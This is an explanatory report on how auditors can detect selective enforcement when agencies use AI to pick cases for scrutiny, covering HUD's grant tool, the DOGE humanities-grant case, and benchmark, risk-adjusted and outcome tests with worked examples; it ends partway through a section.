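# Detecting selective enforcement when government agencies use AI to decide whom to scrutinise

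## How agencies use AI to choose whom to scrutinise

Selective enforcement means applying a rule more strictly to some people than to others in the same position, because of who they are. For example, a tax office enforces selectively if it audits members of one church on evidence it would ignore in anyone else's return. Agencies have to choose which cases to examine because none has the staff to examine every return, claim or grant. A scrutiny decision is the choice to review, audit, search or investigate a case. The eligible pool is all the cases the agency could have chosen, including those it left alone.

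Agencies now use artificial intelligence to help make many of these choices. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for the body that advises US agencies on procedure, gives two examples: the Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to pick out suspicious filings and possible insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with automated targeting of inspections. Tax authorities choose returns for audit in a similar way, and Britain's welfare department uses a model to flag benefit claims. In October 2026, Graham reported in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* that the US Transportation Department was screening applicants for research grants for links to foreign adversaries. Researchers counted 157 uses of AI across 64 federal agencies in 2020. Agencies reported roughly 3,600 for 2025,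 according to FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* (2026), though only some of those uses involve enforcement.

The arguments for these tools mostly concern money and staff. Public programmes lose large sums to error and fraud. *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud* (Weidinger, 2026) cites the Labor Department's admission that 36 percent of payments under a pandemic unemployment scheme were improper. Karanicolas adds that regulated people and firms are growing more sophisticated, and that agencies may need better tools to keep up. The arguments against the tools are that they can be biased and inaccurate, that their decisions are difficult to explain to the people affected, and that there is no working definition of "fair" against which to measure them.

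### One claim, from policy to penalty

Suppose a tenant claims help with the rent from an agency that uses an AI system to decide which claims its officials examine.

Ministers or senior officials first decide which violations the agency will look for, such as undeclared income or an undeclared partner living at the address. A minister who wants to burden a disfavoured group can do so at this stage without naming the group, by targeting the kind of violation most common in it and neglecting others that are just as serious. An agency may also burden a group unintentionally. For example, if it wants quick savings, it may concentrate on paperwork mistakes, which would burden most the claimants who have trouble reading the official language.

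Next, the agency assembles what it knows about the tenant. It usually builds the system from records of past investigations, which show violations only among people it chose to examine. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If inspectors spent ten years visiting homes in one district, the agency's files will show many violations there and none in a district that had just as many but no inspectors. A designer can also deliberately include a proxy for group membership, such as postcode or place of birth.

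The system uses the data to produce a score or, if it includes a large language model, a written assessment. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a simple scoring system that DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, ran from 2012 to 2023. DUO wanted to check that students who received a grant for living away from their parents really lived away from them. Fixed rules based on three variables gave each student a score between 0 and 180. The agency sorted the scores into six categories, from "very high" to "unknown", and analysts used these categories and written instructions to choose students for investigation. Such a system can overstate the risk in one group because its rules rest on lopsided records, or because somebody decided to add points for that group. A language model may apply a stricter standard to one group because it was instructed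 to be wary of a certain kind of organisation, or because it is influenced by a name or turn of phrase that nobody asked it to consider.

The agency then needs a threshold, the level of risk above which it scrutinises a case. It may set one in advance, or it may rank the claims by risk and let officials work down the list until they run out of time, in which case the threshold is the risk of the last claim they reach. An agency could quietly set a lower threshold for one group, but thresholds can also differ without anyone deciding that they should. Two regional offices with the same software and instructions can end up with different thresholds if one has more investigators per claim and gets further down its list. If a minority lives mostly in the better-staffed region, most of its members will face the lower threshold.

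At this point an official opens the tenant's file, sees the system's output and decides whether to go ahead. If the official departs from the system's recommendation, that is an override. Even when the scores are even-handed, officials can create a double standard by approving flagged claims from people like themselves and pursuing the rest. They can also follow a skewed score without noticing that it is skewed. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, warns that fraud examiners rely too heavily on risk scores and gravitate towards familiar patterns of fraud. Karanicolas likewise finds the "human in the loop" an unsatisfactory safeguard, because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful.

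Examinations vary in depth. The tenant might get a letter asking for one bank statement, or a visit from an inspector who demands a year's accounts. Deeper examinations find more violations, so an agency that routinely examines one group's claims more deeply will record more violations in that group even if both groups behave identically. Those records will then be used as data for the next version of the system.

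The last step is the sanction, which may be a correction, repayment, a fine or a referral for prosecution. The choice depends largely on how the official classifies what he has found. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reported $5.8 billion of "unknown" payments in its 2025 accounts and then investigated. Its entry on the federal payment-accuracy site, *Department of Housing and Urban Development*, attributes many of them to timing differences, mismatched data or permitted exceptions, with no money lost. An official who finds such a discrepancy could treat it as a mistake in one tenant's case and as suspected fraud in another's.

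### Burden, double standard and intention

An auditor who suspects this agency of unfairness could be looking for any of three things, and they need different evidence.

A difference in burden means that the agency scrutinises one group more often or more deeply than another. Burden matters even when an examination finds nothing. *Grants Management*, a December 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that extra review of grants at the health department had lengthened payment times and created difficulties for grantees. But honest enforcement can produce unequal burdens if one group's claims more often show signs of a violation.

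An agency has a double standard when it applies different thresholds to different groups, and so acts on weaker suspicion against some people than against others. The two regional offices above produce one by accident.

An intention to target a group means that somebody chose harsher treatment for it because of who its members are. That person will often create a double standard, but doesn't have to. A minister can choose which violation the agency looks for, let it apply a single threshold to everyone, and still get the result he wanted. Comparing thresholds would not reveal this targeting, and any evidence of it would be in how he came to choose that violation.

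American discrimination law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a characteristic such as race or religion, from disparate impact, which means that a rule that is neutral on its face falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification. These categories match the three findings only loosely, because an unequal burden can be lawful and because courts that hear claims of selective prosecution ask for proof of purpose as well as effect. According to a summary in PRIA's *HUD Seeks Feedback on Choice Neighborhoods Paperwork*, HUD proposed in 2026 to remove the rules that make recipients of its money liable for disparate impact. If other agencies did the same, evidence of unequal burden would carry less legal weight, and evidence of intent would matter more.

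### Notation and a running example

A little notation makes the difference between burden and double standard exact. Let G be the group a person belongs to, and X the information the agency has when it decides. D is the scrutiny decision: 1 if the agency examines the case, 0 if it leaves it alone. Y is 1 if scrutiny finds a violation and 0 if it does not. Nobody observes Y for a case the agency left alone, though it still makes sense to ask what scrutiny would have found. Risk is then

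R = Pr(Y = 1 | X),

the probability, given what the agency knows, that scrutiny would find a violation. Risk describes how a case looks from the agency's desk. An entirely honest tenant may have a high R because his circumstances resemble those of people who cheated.

The agency scrutinises a member of group g when risk exceeds the threshold for that group:

D = 1 if R > t_g.

A double standard between groups A and B means that t_A and t_B differ. The system's score is only an estimate of R, and errors in that estimate can hide a double standard. Suppose the software reports twice the true risk for everyone in group B and the correct risk for everyone in group A. A single cut-off of 10% on the score then amounts to a true-risk threshold of 10% for group A and 5% for group B, although the agency can truthfully tell an auditor that it applies the same cut-off to everyone.

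In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency has 10,000 claims from each of two groups and knows each claim's risk exactly.

| Risk that a review would find a violation | Claims from group A | Claims from group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The columns show each group's risk distribution, which is how risk is spread across its members. If the agency reviewed everything, it would expect to find 1,350 violations in group A (350 + 400 + 600) and 2,050 in group B (250 + 600 + 1,200). Group B may have more violations because its members have irregular earnings, which are easy to report wrongly, or live under more complicated rules, rather than because they are less honest.

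In this example, a fair agency sets t_A = t_B = 10%. It reviews every claim at 20% or 60% risk and leaves the 5% claims alone, whichever group they come from. An unfair agency might keep t_B at 10% and raise t_A to 30%. It would then review a group B claim at 20% risk but not a group A claim at the same risk.

A real auditor cannot see the table or the thresholds, which would be enough to tell the two agencies apart immediately. The auditor has only a list of scrutiny decisions, part of X, the results of the reviews that took place and, sometimes, a record of who belongs to which group.

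### The housing department's grant-review tool

HUD sends roughly $77 billion a year to grantees, including public housing authorities and programmes for homeless people. Irving Dennis, its acting chief financial officer, told a Senate committee in July 2026 that the department does not know how grantees spend the money. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) reported that he planned to address this with an AI tool that would gather information on every cheque a grantee writes to a vendor, together with the invoice or contract behind it. He aimed to launch it on 30 September.

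HUD proposed to collect records including itemised invoices, proof of payment and signed contracts (Housing Online, 2026). *HUD is Planning on Hobbling Federal Financial Assistance for Housing* (Hanes, 2026), a hostile but well-documented newsletter article, quotes contracting papers that call for machine learning to detect possible fraud, waste and abuse, along with checks on compliance and prices. Dennis called a pilot with ten grantees a "great success". Hanes says there were nine and notes that HUD has not published the results.

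There is a case for the tool. HUD expected the reporting requirement to reach 30,000 grantees, and an association of housing officials had called reviewing such detailed data for every grantee "an impossible task". Software might make that review possible. HUD also said that the new records would in time replace some existing reporting, and Dennis promised that grantees could submit data as often as suited them. The tool could also be fairer, because if every payment goes through the same check, officials no longer decide on a hunch whose books to open.

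The housing and technology experts who spoke to FedScoop saw possible gains in efficiency too, but they worried that the tool would make funding less certain, that small grantees could not afford to contest its errors, and that it would make politically motivated decisions possible. Hanes found no account of how HUD would handle false positives. HUD estimates that compliance would cost $8,834,400 a year, or about $294 per grantee, which Hanes thinks is far too low. FedScoop asked dozens of housing organisations about the plan a week before the intended launch. None had heard of the tool, and HUD's public inventory of AI uses had no matching entry.

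The political worry was about what the tool would let officials do, since it had not yet led to anyone being treated badly. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) argues that pervasive surveillance could give police grounds to arrest almost anyone for something minor, such as jaywalking, and that the government could then use that discretion against people it dislikes. The same could happen with grant accounts. A check of every invoice will turn up some discrepancy at nearly every large grantee, and most will be harmless, as most of HUD's "unknown" payments proved to be. Because the software checks everyone, officials choose whom to scrutinise when they decide which flagged payments to pursue, so an auditor needs to know whose payments they pursued and whose they let go.

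There is reason to suspect that politics could influence whom agencies scrutinise. In 2026 Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, confirmed to a congressional committee that his office was working on technology, including AI, to help agencies keep grants in line with the president's agenda. He defended this as what any elected administration does, and said that agency officials would still make the decisions and that no such tool had yet flagged a grant. A government may prefer some purposes to others when it awards grants. It becomes selective enforcement when that preference also affects how grantees are checked, so that a grantee out of favour has to account for invoices that nobody would query from a favoured one.

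### What AI changes for an auditor

In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used a single ChatGPT prompt to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* quotes the prompt as "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT was to answer yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. One of the two officials in charge testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and had no idea how it interpreted the term, according to the ruling as quoted in Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*. The standard therefore depended on the model's interpretation of DEI. The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. The projects labelled as DEI included an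 anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

In May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, held the cancellations unconstitutional. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that she found viewpoint discrimination and rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any such sorting, writing that ChatGPT "was the Government's chosen instrument". She also held that singling out grants made under President Biden was discrimination by perceived political association, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). This case is not an example of a skewed threshold, because the officials were not looking for violations and the label alone could end a project's funding. But the same method could be used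 in enforcement. Asking ChatGPT one short question about every file did work that would once have taken many reviewers.

Those reviewers provided some protection, because an agency head who wanted to hold a group to a stricter standard used to need many subordinates to go along, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. Tokson makes this point about soldiers and police, arguing that automated systems carry out orders without hesitation and that full automation removes the employees who might have blown the whistle. The same is true of desk work, where changing one line of a prompt or one numerical cut-off can alter how a system treats millions of claims, perhaps without a single caseworker noticing.

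Auditors can, however, test software in ways they cannot test an official. They can give a system the same file twice, changing only the name, and compare the answers, whereas a caseworker would remember the first file. They can also read the system's instructions, as the judge could in the humanities case. A human reviewer's unspoken prejudice leaves no such record. These checks depend on the agency having kept the exact version of the model, the instructions and the inputs, which is far from guaranteed when it rents a commercial model that the supplier keeps updating. A rerun also reproduces only the software's part in the decision, not the choices of officials who set the objective, overrode the score or decided how hard to look.

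Few outsiders have so far been able to study both parts together. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency using five years of real decisions, notes that there is little evidence on how public-sector AI behaves inside the organisations that use it. More often, outsiders start with only the number of people from each group in the eligible pool and the number from each group that the agency chose.

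## Comparing how often groups are scrutinised

A benchmark test compares how often an agency scrutinises different groups, with or without adjustment for other differences between them. It doesn't require information about what the scrutiny found, so an outsider who has only counts can start with this test.

The auditor first settles the eligible pool, then divides the number of cases the agency scrutinised in each group by the number of that group's cases in the pool. The difference between the two rates is the raw gap:

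Pr(D = 1 | G = B) − Pr(D = 1 | G = A).

In the running example, the fair agency reviews 3,000 of group A's 10,000 claims (30%) and 5,000 of group B's (50%). The gap of 20 percentage points is a real difference in burden, but it arises because more of group B's claims carry a risk of 20% or 60%, not because the agency applies a double standard. Equal rates wouldn't prove that the agency treats both groups alike, either. Suppose it wanted to look fair and reviewed 3,000 claims from each group, taking all of group B's claims at 60% risk but only a third of those at 20%. The gap would vanish, but the agency would now be applying a double standard, because it would still review every group A claim at 20% risk.

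Auditors therefore try to compare like with like. They sort the pool into strata of cases that resemble each other in every respect that might justify scrutiny, work out the gap within each stratum, and average those gaps, weighting each by the stratum's share of the pool:

adjusted gap = Σₓ [Pr(D = 1 | G = B, X = x) − Pr(D = 1 | G = A, X = x)] · Pr(X = x).

If researchers could sort claims by true risk, each row of the earlier table would be a stratum. The fair agency treats the groups alike in every row, so its adjusted gap is zero. The unfair agency, with its higher threshold for group A, treats them differently only at 20% risk, where it reviews all of group B's claims and none of group A's. Claims at that risk level make up 5,000 of the 20,000 in the pool, so the adjusted gap is 25 points. The raw gap is 40 points, and the other 15 come from group B's higher risk. Most researchers use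 a regression instead of strata because real cases differ in too many ways to fill every stratum, but the logic is the same.

Auditors cannot see true risk, so they have to choose a pool within which to compare groups and a list of characteristics to adjust for. A bad choice of either can create a misleading gap in scrutiny rates between groups or hide a real one.

### Whom to count

Police forces record the drivers they stop, but there is no record of everyone they could have stopped. Grogger and Ridgeway (2005), in *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops from Behind a Veil of Darkness*, call estimating this group the key problem in testing for racial profiling. Many researchers use the resident population from the census instead. RAND's *Assessing Racial Profiling More Credibly* points out that this ignores how people drive and how exposed they are to the police. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo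 (2020) add in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that police often stop people who live elsewhere. Making no estimate of who could have been stopped is worse still. Knox and colleagues describe a study that looked only at fatal police shootings and concluded that there was no bias against minorities because most of the victims were white. That follows only if police encounter white and minority civilians in equal numbers.

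Scrutiny rates are easier to compare at tax and benefit agencies, because these agencies have a list of every return or claim. Their auditors can still use the wrong population as the baseline. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a town's residents but 25% of its housing claimants. If auditors used the town's residents as the baseline, even random checks of claims would appear to target the group.

The comparison also depends on the unit used to calculate the rate. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 grantees, and a grant-checking office queries 200 payments from each group. Both groups average two queries per grantee. But if group A's grantees made 40,000 payments and group B's made 10,000, the office queried 0.5% of group A's payments and 2% of group B's. An auditor interested in the burden on each organisation would use the rate per grantee, while one looking for a double standard in how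 the office judges payments would have to use the rate per payment.

### Reasons the auditor cannot see

Omitted-variable bias arises when the auditor fails to adjust for a factor that legitimately affects the decision and is more common in one group. The gap caused by that factor then looks like discrimination.

The best-known dispute about this concerns mortgages in Boston. Federal disclosure data for 1990 showed that lenders were two to three times as likely to refuse black and Hispanic applicants as white ones. Lenders replied that the data left out credit histories, the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, and other things they consider. To test this, Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked 131 lenders for 38 further facts about nearly every black and Hispanic applicant in the area and a random sample of 3,300 white applicants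 for their study, *Mortgage Lending in Boston*.

The lenders were partly right. Minority applicants had heavier debts, smaller down payments and weaker credit histories on average. Once Munnell and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences, the ratio of minority to white refusal rates fell from 2.7 to about 1.6. But lenders refused 11% of white applicants, and the model implied that they would still refuse 17% of minority applicants with the same characteristics.

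The economists traced this gap to the lenders' discretion. Minority applicants with spotless records were almost certain to get a loan, but more than 80% of all applicants had some flaw, and lenders seemed more willing to overlook flaws in white applicants. Bank examiners, who read one file at a time, had great trouble finding discrimination because nearly every refused application contained something that could justify the refusal. An official who works through flagged benefit claims has much the same discretion, and their decisions look just as defensible when each file is read alone.

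Critics answered that a variable missing from the study's 38 might explain the remaining gap. American Banker's *Boston Fed's Bias Study Was Deeply Flawed* complained that the economists had not recorded whether each applicant's credit history met the lender's own guidelines. It also argued that lenders were sensibly refusing buyers of cheaper homes because those homes' prices were falling fastest. Browne and Tootell, who co-wrote the study, replied in 1995 that they had tested most of the supposedly missing variables or had good substitutes for them, and that most of the alleged data errors were not errors. They also said the result held when the equation was set up differently, except when the sample was split in a way that lost most of the refused minority applicants. Day and Liebowitz (1998), in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities*, reported that the evidence of discrimination disappeared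 when they removed the most severe irregularities in the data.

A hidden factor could explain the remaining gap only if it was more common among minority applicants, made lenders more likely to refuse, and was not already captured by the 38 variables. Those conditions are hard to meet together, but not impossible. The dispute over data errors seems more serious, because a result is less reliable if it depends on which records researchers discard. The study is good evidence that the raw ratio exaggerated any double standard, but weaker evidence of its size.

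An auditor can more easily account for what influenced an AI system's score than for what influenced a person's decision. A loan officer may react to an applicant's manner, which isn't recorded on any form, whereas a scoring system can use only the inputs it receives. If the agency has kept all of those inputs, the auditor can adjust for everything that influenced the score. However, the officials who act on the score may still know things that aren't in the file.

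### Controls that hide discrimination

Adjusting for every available variable can hide discrimination, because some variables reflect the discrimination that the auditor is looking for, and adjusting for them removes it from the result. This is called included-variable bias. The variable that American Banker called for may be an example. Whether a credit history "meets guidelines" can be a matter of the lender's judgement, and if lenders judged minority applicants' histories more harshly, adjusting for that judgement would hide the difference in treatment.

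The classic case is redlining, the practice of denying mortgages and federal loan insurance to people from minority neighbourhoods. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) note in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that an analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because it would compare black borrowers with white borrowers from the same neighbourhood, whom the lender also refused.

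The same thing can happen with benefit claims. Suppose that 8,000 of group B's 10,000 claims come from the north of a city, 8,000 of group A's 10,000 come from the south, and claims are equally risky everywhere. The agency reviews 40% of northern claims and 10% of southern ones. It therefore reviews 34% of group B's claims and 16% of group A's. Within each district, the agency reviews both groups' claims at the same rate, so an auditor who adjusts for district finds no gap, even if someone chose to target the north because group B lives there.

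Leaving out location altogether is not safe either, because location may be related to real differences in risk. In their study of Boston lenders, Munnell and colleagues measured the financial risk of property in each census tract directly, using the ratio of rents to the value of rental housing. They did not use a separate control for each tract, because minorities were concentrated in a few tracts and lenders might have been reacting to a tract's racial make-up.

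A job requirement can hide discrimination in the same way a postcode can. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that would not promote employees without a high-school diploma. The rule held back mostly black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. The legal scholar Ian Ayres, whom Jung and colleagues quote, observes that controlling for diplomas in a regression would probably have shrunk the measured racial gap, even though the plaintiffs were challenging the diploma rule itself.

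### Comparing cases at equal risk

The auditor needs to let each variable count only as far as it predicts violations. Jung and colleagues propose a method for this called risk-adjusted regression.

The auditor begins by estimating the risk of every case in the pool. To do this, the auditor trains a statistical model on the cases that the agency scrutinised, since only those have a known result, and then applies it to the rest:

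R̂ = estimate of Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G, X).

The model uses everything the agency recorded before deciding whom to scrutinise, and also group membership, because omitting the group can distort the estimates. Women, for example, reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignored sex would overstate women's risk.

The auditor then fits a second model, which explains the scrutiny decision using only group and estimated risk:

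log [Pr(D = 1) / (1 − Pr(D = 1))] = θ_G + h(R̂).

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of scrutiny. The function h describes how those odds change with risk, and θ_G is the amount added for belonging to group G, set to zero for group A. If θ_B is also zero, cases of equal risk have equal odds of scrutiny in both groups. Otherwise the odds for group B are e^θ_B times those for group A at the same risk. A postcode can now affect the comparison only through the violations it predicts. In the two-district example it predicts none, so the comparison again shows the full gap between 34% and 16%.

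Finally, the auditor checks how much a factor that officials noticed but did not record could distort the estimate of θ_B. The auditor assumes values for how common the factor is in each group and how much it raises the odds of scrutiny and of a violation. Repeating the calculation over a range of these values gives the highest and lowest plausible values for θ_B.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011, examining whether officers frisked the person for weapons. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of being frisked were therefore about 1.7 times as high for black and Hispanic people as for white people. Controlling for all the recorded circumstances in an ordinary regression reduced this ratio to about 1.2, while adjusting for risk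 alone raised it to about 2.

The ordinary regression gave such a low figure because it controlled for every recorded circumstance, as if each were a justification. One of these, "furtive movements", was correlated with race but poorly predicted whether the person had a weapon. The risk-adjusted figure is even higher than the raw one because the white people whom police stopped were more likely to be armed. The model put their average risk at 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people. Adjusting for precinct and type of location, in case police had reasons to frisk more readily in some places, left the ratio for black people at about 2 and lowered the ratio for Hispanic people only from 1.9 to 1.6. A hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon could not have removed the gap either.

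A gap like this is evidence of a double standard in effect, but it doesn't show what anyone intended. Jung and colleagues also built a simulated city where race played no direct part in decisions to frisk. Minorities' odds of being frisked were still 1.6 to 1.7 times those of equally risky whites, because the simulated officers responded to circumstances that had little to do with weapons. A carelessly built scoring system could produce a similar gap in the same way.

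The data requirements are heavy. The auditor needs the group, the recorded information and the decision for every case in the pool, including those the agency left alone, and the result for every case it scrutinised. The agency also needs a clear objective. Frisks are meant to find weapons, so the auditor can sensibly adjust for the chance of finding one. A tax office may reasonably prefer a 10% chance of recovering £50,000 to a 20% chance of recovering £100, in which case the auditor should adjust for the expected recovery instead. A single ratio can also hide differences between risk levels. New York police frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk black people, but frisked high-risk Hispanic people less often than high-risk black people.

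The more strictly an AI system enforces a cut-off, the less the agency's files can show about the cases below it. Police in New York frisked people at every level of risk, so there were results across the whole range. The unfair benefits agency, however, never reviews a group A claim at 20% risk, so an auditor has to assume that such claims would turn out like group B claims with similar records. Only reviews of cases chosen by lottery can supply the missing results.

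### When the records start with a biased choice

An auditor who can get records only of reviewed claims may be tempted to compare what happened next to each group, such as how often inspectors visited.

Knox and colleagues explain why this can mislead. Suppose officers stop white people only when they see a serious crime, such as an assault, but stop everyone else regardless of what they are doing. Police will probably use force on a larger share of the white people they stop, because more of those people are violent suspects. Comparing how often police use force in stops would then suggest a bias against white people.

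The unfair benefits agency shows the same pattern. Suppose its inspectors are even-handed and visit half of the reviewed claimants at 60% risk and a tenth of those at 20%. The agency reviewed only 1,000 claims from group A, all at 60% risk, so inspectors visit 50% of those claimants. It reviewed 5,000 from group B, most at 20% risk, so inspectors visit only 26%. The inspectors therefore look lenient towards group B. They would still look lenient if they were harsher on group B, visiting 60% of its reviewed claimants at 60% risk and 20% of those at 20% risk, because they would visit only 36% of its reviewed claimants overall.

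To measure how much this matters, Knox and colleagues reanalysed about 5 million New York stops from 2003 to 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had used in an earlier study. A comparison among stops implied that about 10% of the uses of force against black and Hispanic people would not have happened had those people been white. After a correction for biased stops, the figure was 39%. The correction requires an estimate of the share of stops that were themselves discriminatory, which police records cannot supply. The researchers took a figure of 32% for stops of black people from earlier work, and they also assumed that police never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person pass. The 39% is only as good as those assumptions, although it would take a much smaller share of discriminatory stops to bring it back near 10%. (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in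 *Corrigendum*, fixed a coding error in one table, which altered some estimates slightly and no conclusions.)

Data on the people whom police saw but did not stop would make the borrowed figure unnecessary. Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras to count passing cars, so that researchers can multiply the rate among stopped people by the rate of stops:

Pr(force | G) = Pr(force | stopped, G) × Pr(stopped | G).

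A benefits agency already has the equivalent count in its list of claims. With even-handed inspectors, the unfair agency reviews 10% of group A claimants and visits 50% of those, or 5% of the whole group. It reviews 50% of group B claimants and visits 26% of those, or 13% of the whole group. This measure correctly shows that group B bears the heavier burden. The comparison still needs adjusting for risk, since the fair agency with the same inspectors would visit 7% of group A and 13% of group B.

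Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that records of people already selected can still answer the narrower question of whether the later decision-maker treated them differently because of their group. In their example, a prosecutor reads a police file and decides whether to charge the person arrested. One can imagine changing the race stated in the file after the arrest but before the prosecutor reads it. Even if the arrest was biased, the prosecutor's later perception of race cannot have caused it.

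The researcher must be able to adjust for everything that affects the charging decision and differs between the groups, which Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. There must also be comparable cases from both groups, which statisticians call overlap. In simulations with many levels of bias in arrests and charging, Gaebler and colleagues recovered the true bias in charging however biased the arrests were, provided they could adjust for the police report. When they left the report out, they underestimated the bias. They also examined 25,918 real felony arrests in one large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the black people arrested and 50% of the white people, and after adjustment the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

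That result concerns only the charging decision. If police officers had slanted their reports against black suspects, the slant would count as part of the file, not as discrimination by the prosecutor. Similarly, an auditor who compares claims with similar AI-written summaries could clear the officials who read the summaries but miss a bias in how the system writes them.

For the harsher inspectors described above, the method works for part of the caseload. At 60% risk, the auditor can compare reviewed claimants from both groups and see that inspectors visit 60% of those in group B and 50% of those in group A. At 20% risk, there are no reviewed claims from group A, so the auditor cannot compare the groups.

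Much of the disagreement is about whether the records contain what the decision-maker knew. Knox and colleagues doubt that they do for police on the street, who respond to a sense of threat that no form captures well. The assumption is more plausible for officials who work from a file. Gaebler and colleagues concede that their approach is hard to apply when one person makes both decisions, as when an officer stops someone and then uses force, because there may be no moment in between when the perception of race could change. The same problem arises when a language model flags a claim and recommends a home visit in a single answer.

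### The veil of darkness

Grogger and Ridgeway found a way to test traffic stops for racial bias without knowing who was on the road. Police can usually see a driver's race in daylight but often cannot after dark. If they use race to choose whom to stop, minority drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight than in darkness.

Let N be the number of drivers from a group on the road and s the share of them that police stop. The odds that a stopped driver belongs to group B are then

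(N_B / N_A) × (s_B / s_A).

If the mix of drivers is the same in daylight and darkness, dividing the daylight odds by the odds in darkness cancels N_B / N_A and leaves only the change in how police treat the groups. Because the mix differs between noon and midnight, Grogger and Ridgeway used only evening stops and compared those made at the same clock time. Half past six in the evening, for example, is light in summer and dark in winter. RAND researchers applied the approach to 7,607 stops by police in Oakland, California, between June and December 2003, and found no evidence of racial profiling in the decision to stop.

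A null result from this test is only weak evidence against profiling. Street lights make some drivers visible at night, and the car or the neighbourhood may suggest a driver's race, so stops after dark are not fully race-blind and the test tends to understate profiling. Minority drivers may also take more care in daylight because they expect police to single them out, which would give police fewer reasons to stop them when their race is easiest to see. Ross, Ross and Kalinowski (2017), in *Endogenous Driving Behavior in Veil of Darkness Tests for Racial Profiling*, argue that the test therefore cannot distinguish discrimination from reverse discrimination, and note that several prominent applications of it found reverse discrimination in cities with a reputation for targeting minorities.

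For an AI system, the equivalent of darkness would be a period when neither the system nor the officials could see signs of group membership. For example, a software fault might remove names from the files for a month, or a new privacy rule might remove place of birth from the form. Suppose group B's share of the claims chosen for review is 55% in ordinary months and 40% in a month when the signs are hidden. The odds that a chosen claim comes from group B are 1.22 when the signs are visible and 0.67 when they are hidden, so they are about 1.8 times as high when the signs are visible. The auditor needs to know that the mix and riskiness of claims stayed roughly the same, but not how many people in each group claimed.

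An agency could also mask files on purpose. Gaebler and colleagues mention a field trial in which researchers masked race in the police narratives that prosecutors used for real charging decisions. A benefits agency could choose by lottery which claims to mask, so that seasonal changes in who claims would not distort the comparison. If it did not announce the trial, claimants could not behave differently because of it, as drivers may in daylight.

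Masking names may not hide a claimant's group, because a language model can still infer it from a postcode, the name of a school or a turn of phrase. The masked information may also have had a legitimate use. Place of birth, for instance, might help match a claimant to the right tax record, so masking it could change which claims look suspicious for reasons unrelated to group. If masking shifts the mix of chosen claims, the masked information affected who got a review, but the auditor still has to find out whether it also predicted violations.

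## Comparing how often scrutiny finds a violation

If an agency scrutinises one group on weaker grounds than others, it should find violations in a smaller share of the cases it scrutinises in that group. The outcome test compares this share, called the hit rate, across groups. A lower hit rate in one group suggests that the agency applies a lower threshold to that group.

The economist Gary Becker devised the test for employers and lenders. In his *Nobel Lecture* (1993), he criticised studies that compared how often banks refused similar black and white applicants, and said researchers should look at how profitable the loans were. A bank that discriminates will accept a white applicant whose loan is barely profitable and reject an equally good black applicant, so the loans it makes to black applicants should earn more on average. The pattern should reverse in enforcement because audits,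 unlike loans, are unwanted. An agency with a double standard should find violations less often when it examines the disfavoured group.

In the running example, the unfair agency finds 600 violations in the 1,000 claims it reviews from group A, a hit rate of 60%, and 1,800 in the 5,000 it reviews from group B, or 36%. The test correctly suggests that group B faces the lower threshold. In the notation used earlier, the hit rate for group g is

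h_g = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = g) = E[R | R > t_g, G = g].

*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that the rate at which scrutiny finds a violation is the average risk of the cases above the threshold. Raising the threshold drops the least risky of these cases, so the average goes up.

The outcome test seems to avoid the omitted-variable problem. Suppose an official reviews a claim because the claimant sounded evasive on the telephone, but nobody recorded the evasiveness. A benchmark test cannot adjust for it, but the outcome test doesn't have to. If evasiveness is a real sign of a violation, the reviews it prompts will find violations, and if it is a pretext for targeting a group, they will find few. The auditor needs only the group and the result for each scrutinised case, and no information about the cases the agency didn't scrutinise.

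### The average case and the case at the threshold

The fair agency applies the same 10% threshold to both groups. It finds 1,000 violations in the 3,000 claims it reviews from group A (a hit rate of 33.3%) and 1,800 in the 5,000 it reviews from group B (36%). An auditor relying on the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the agency is biased against group A.

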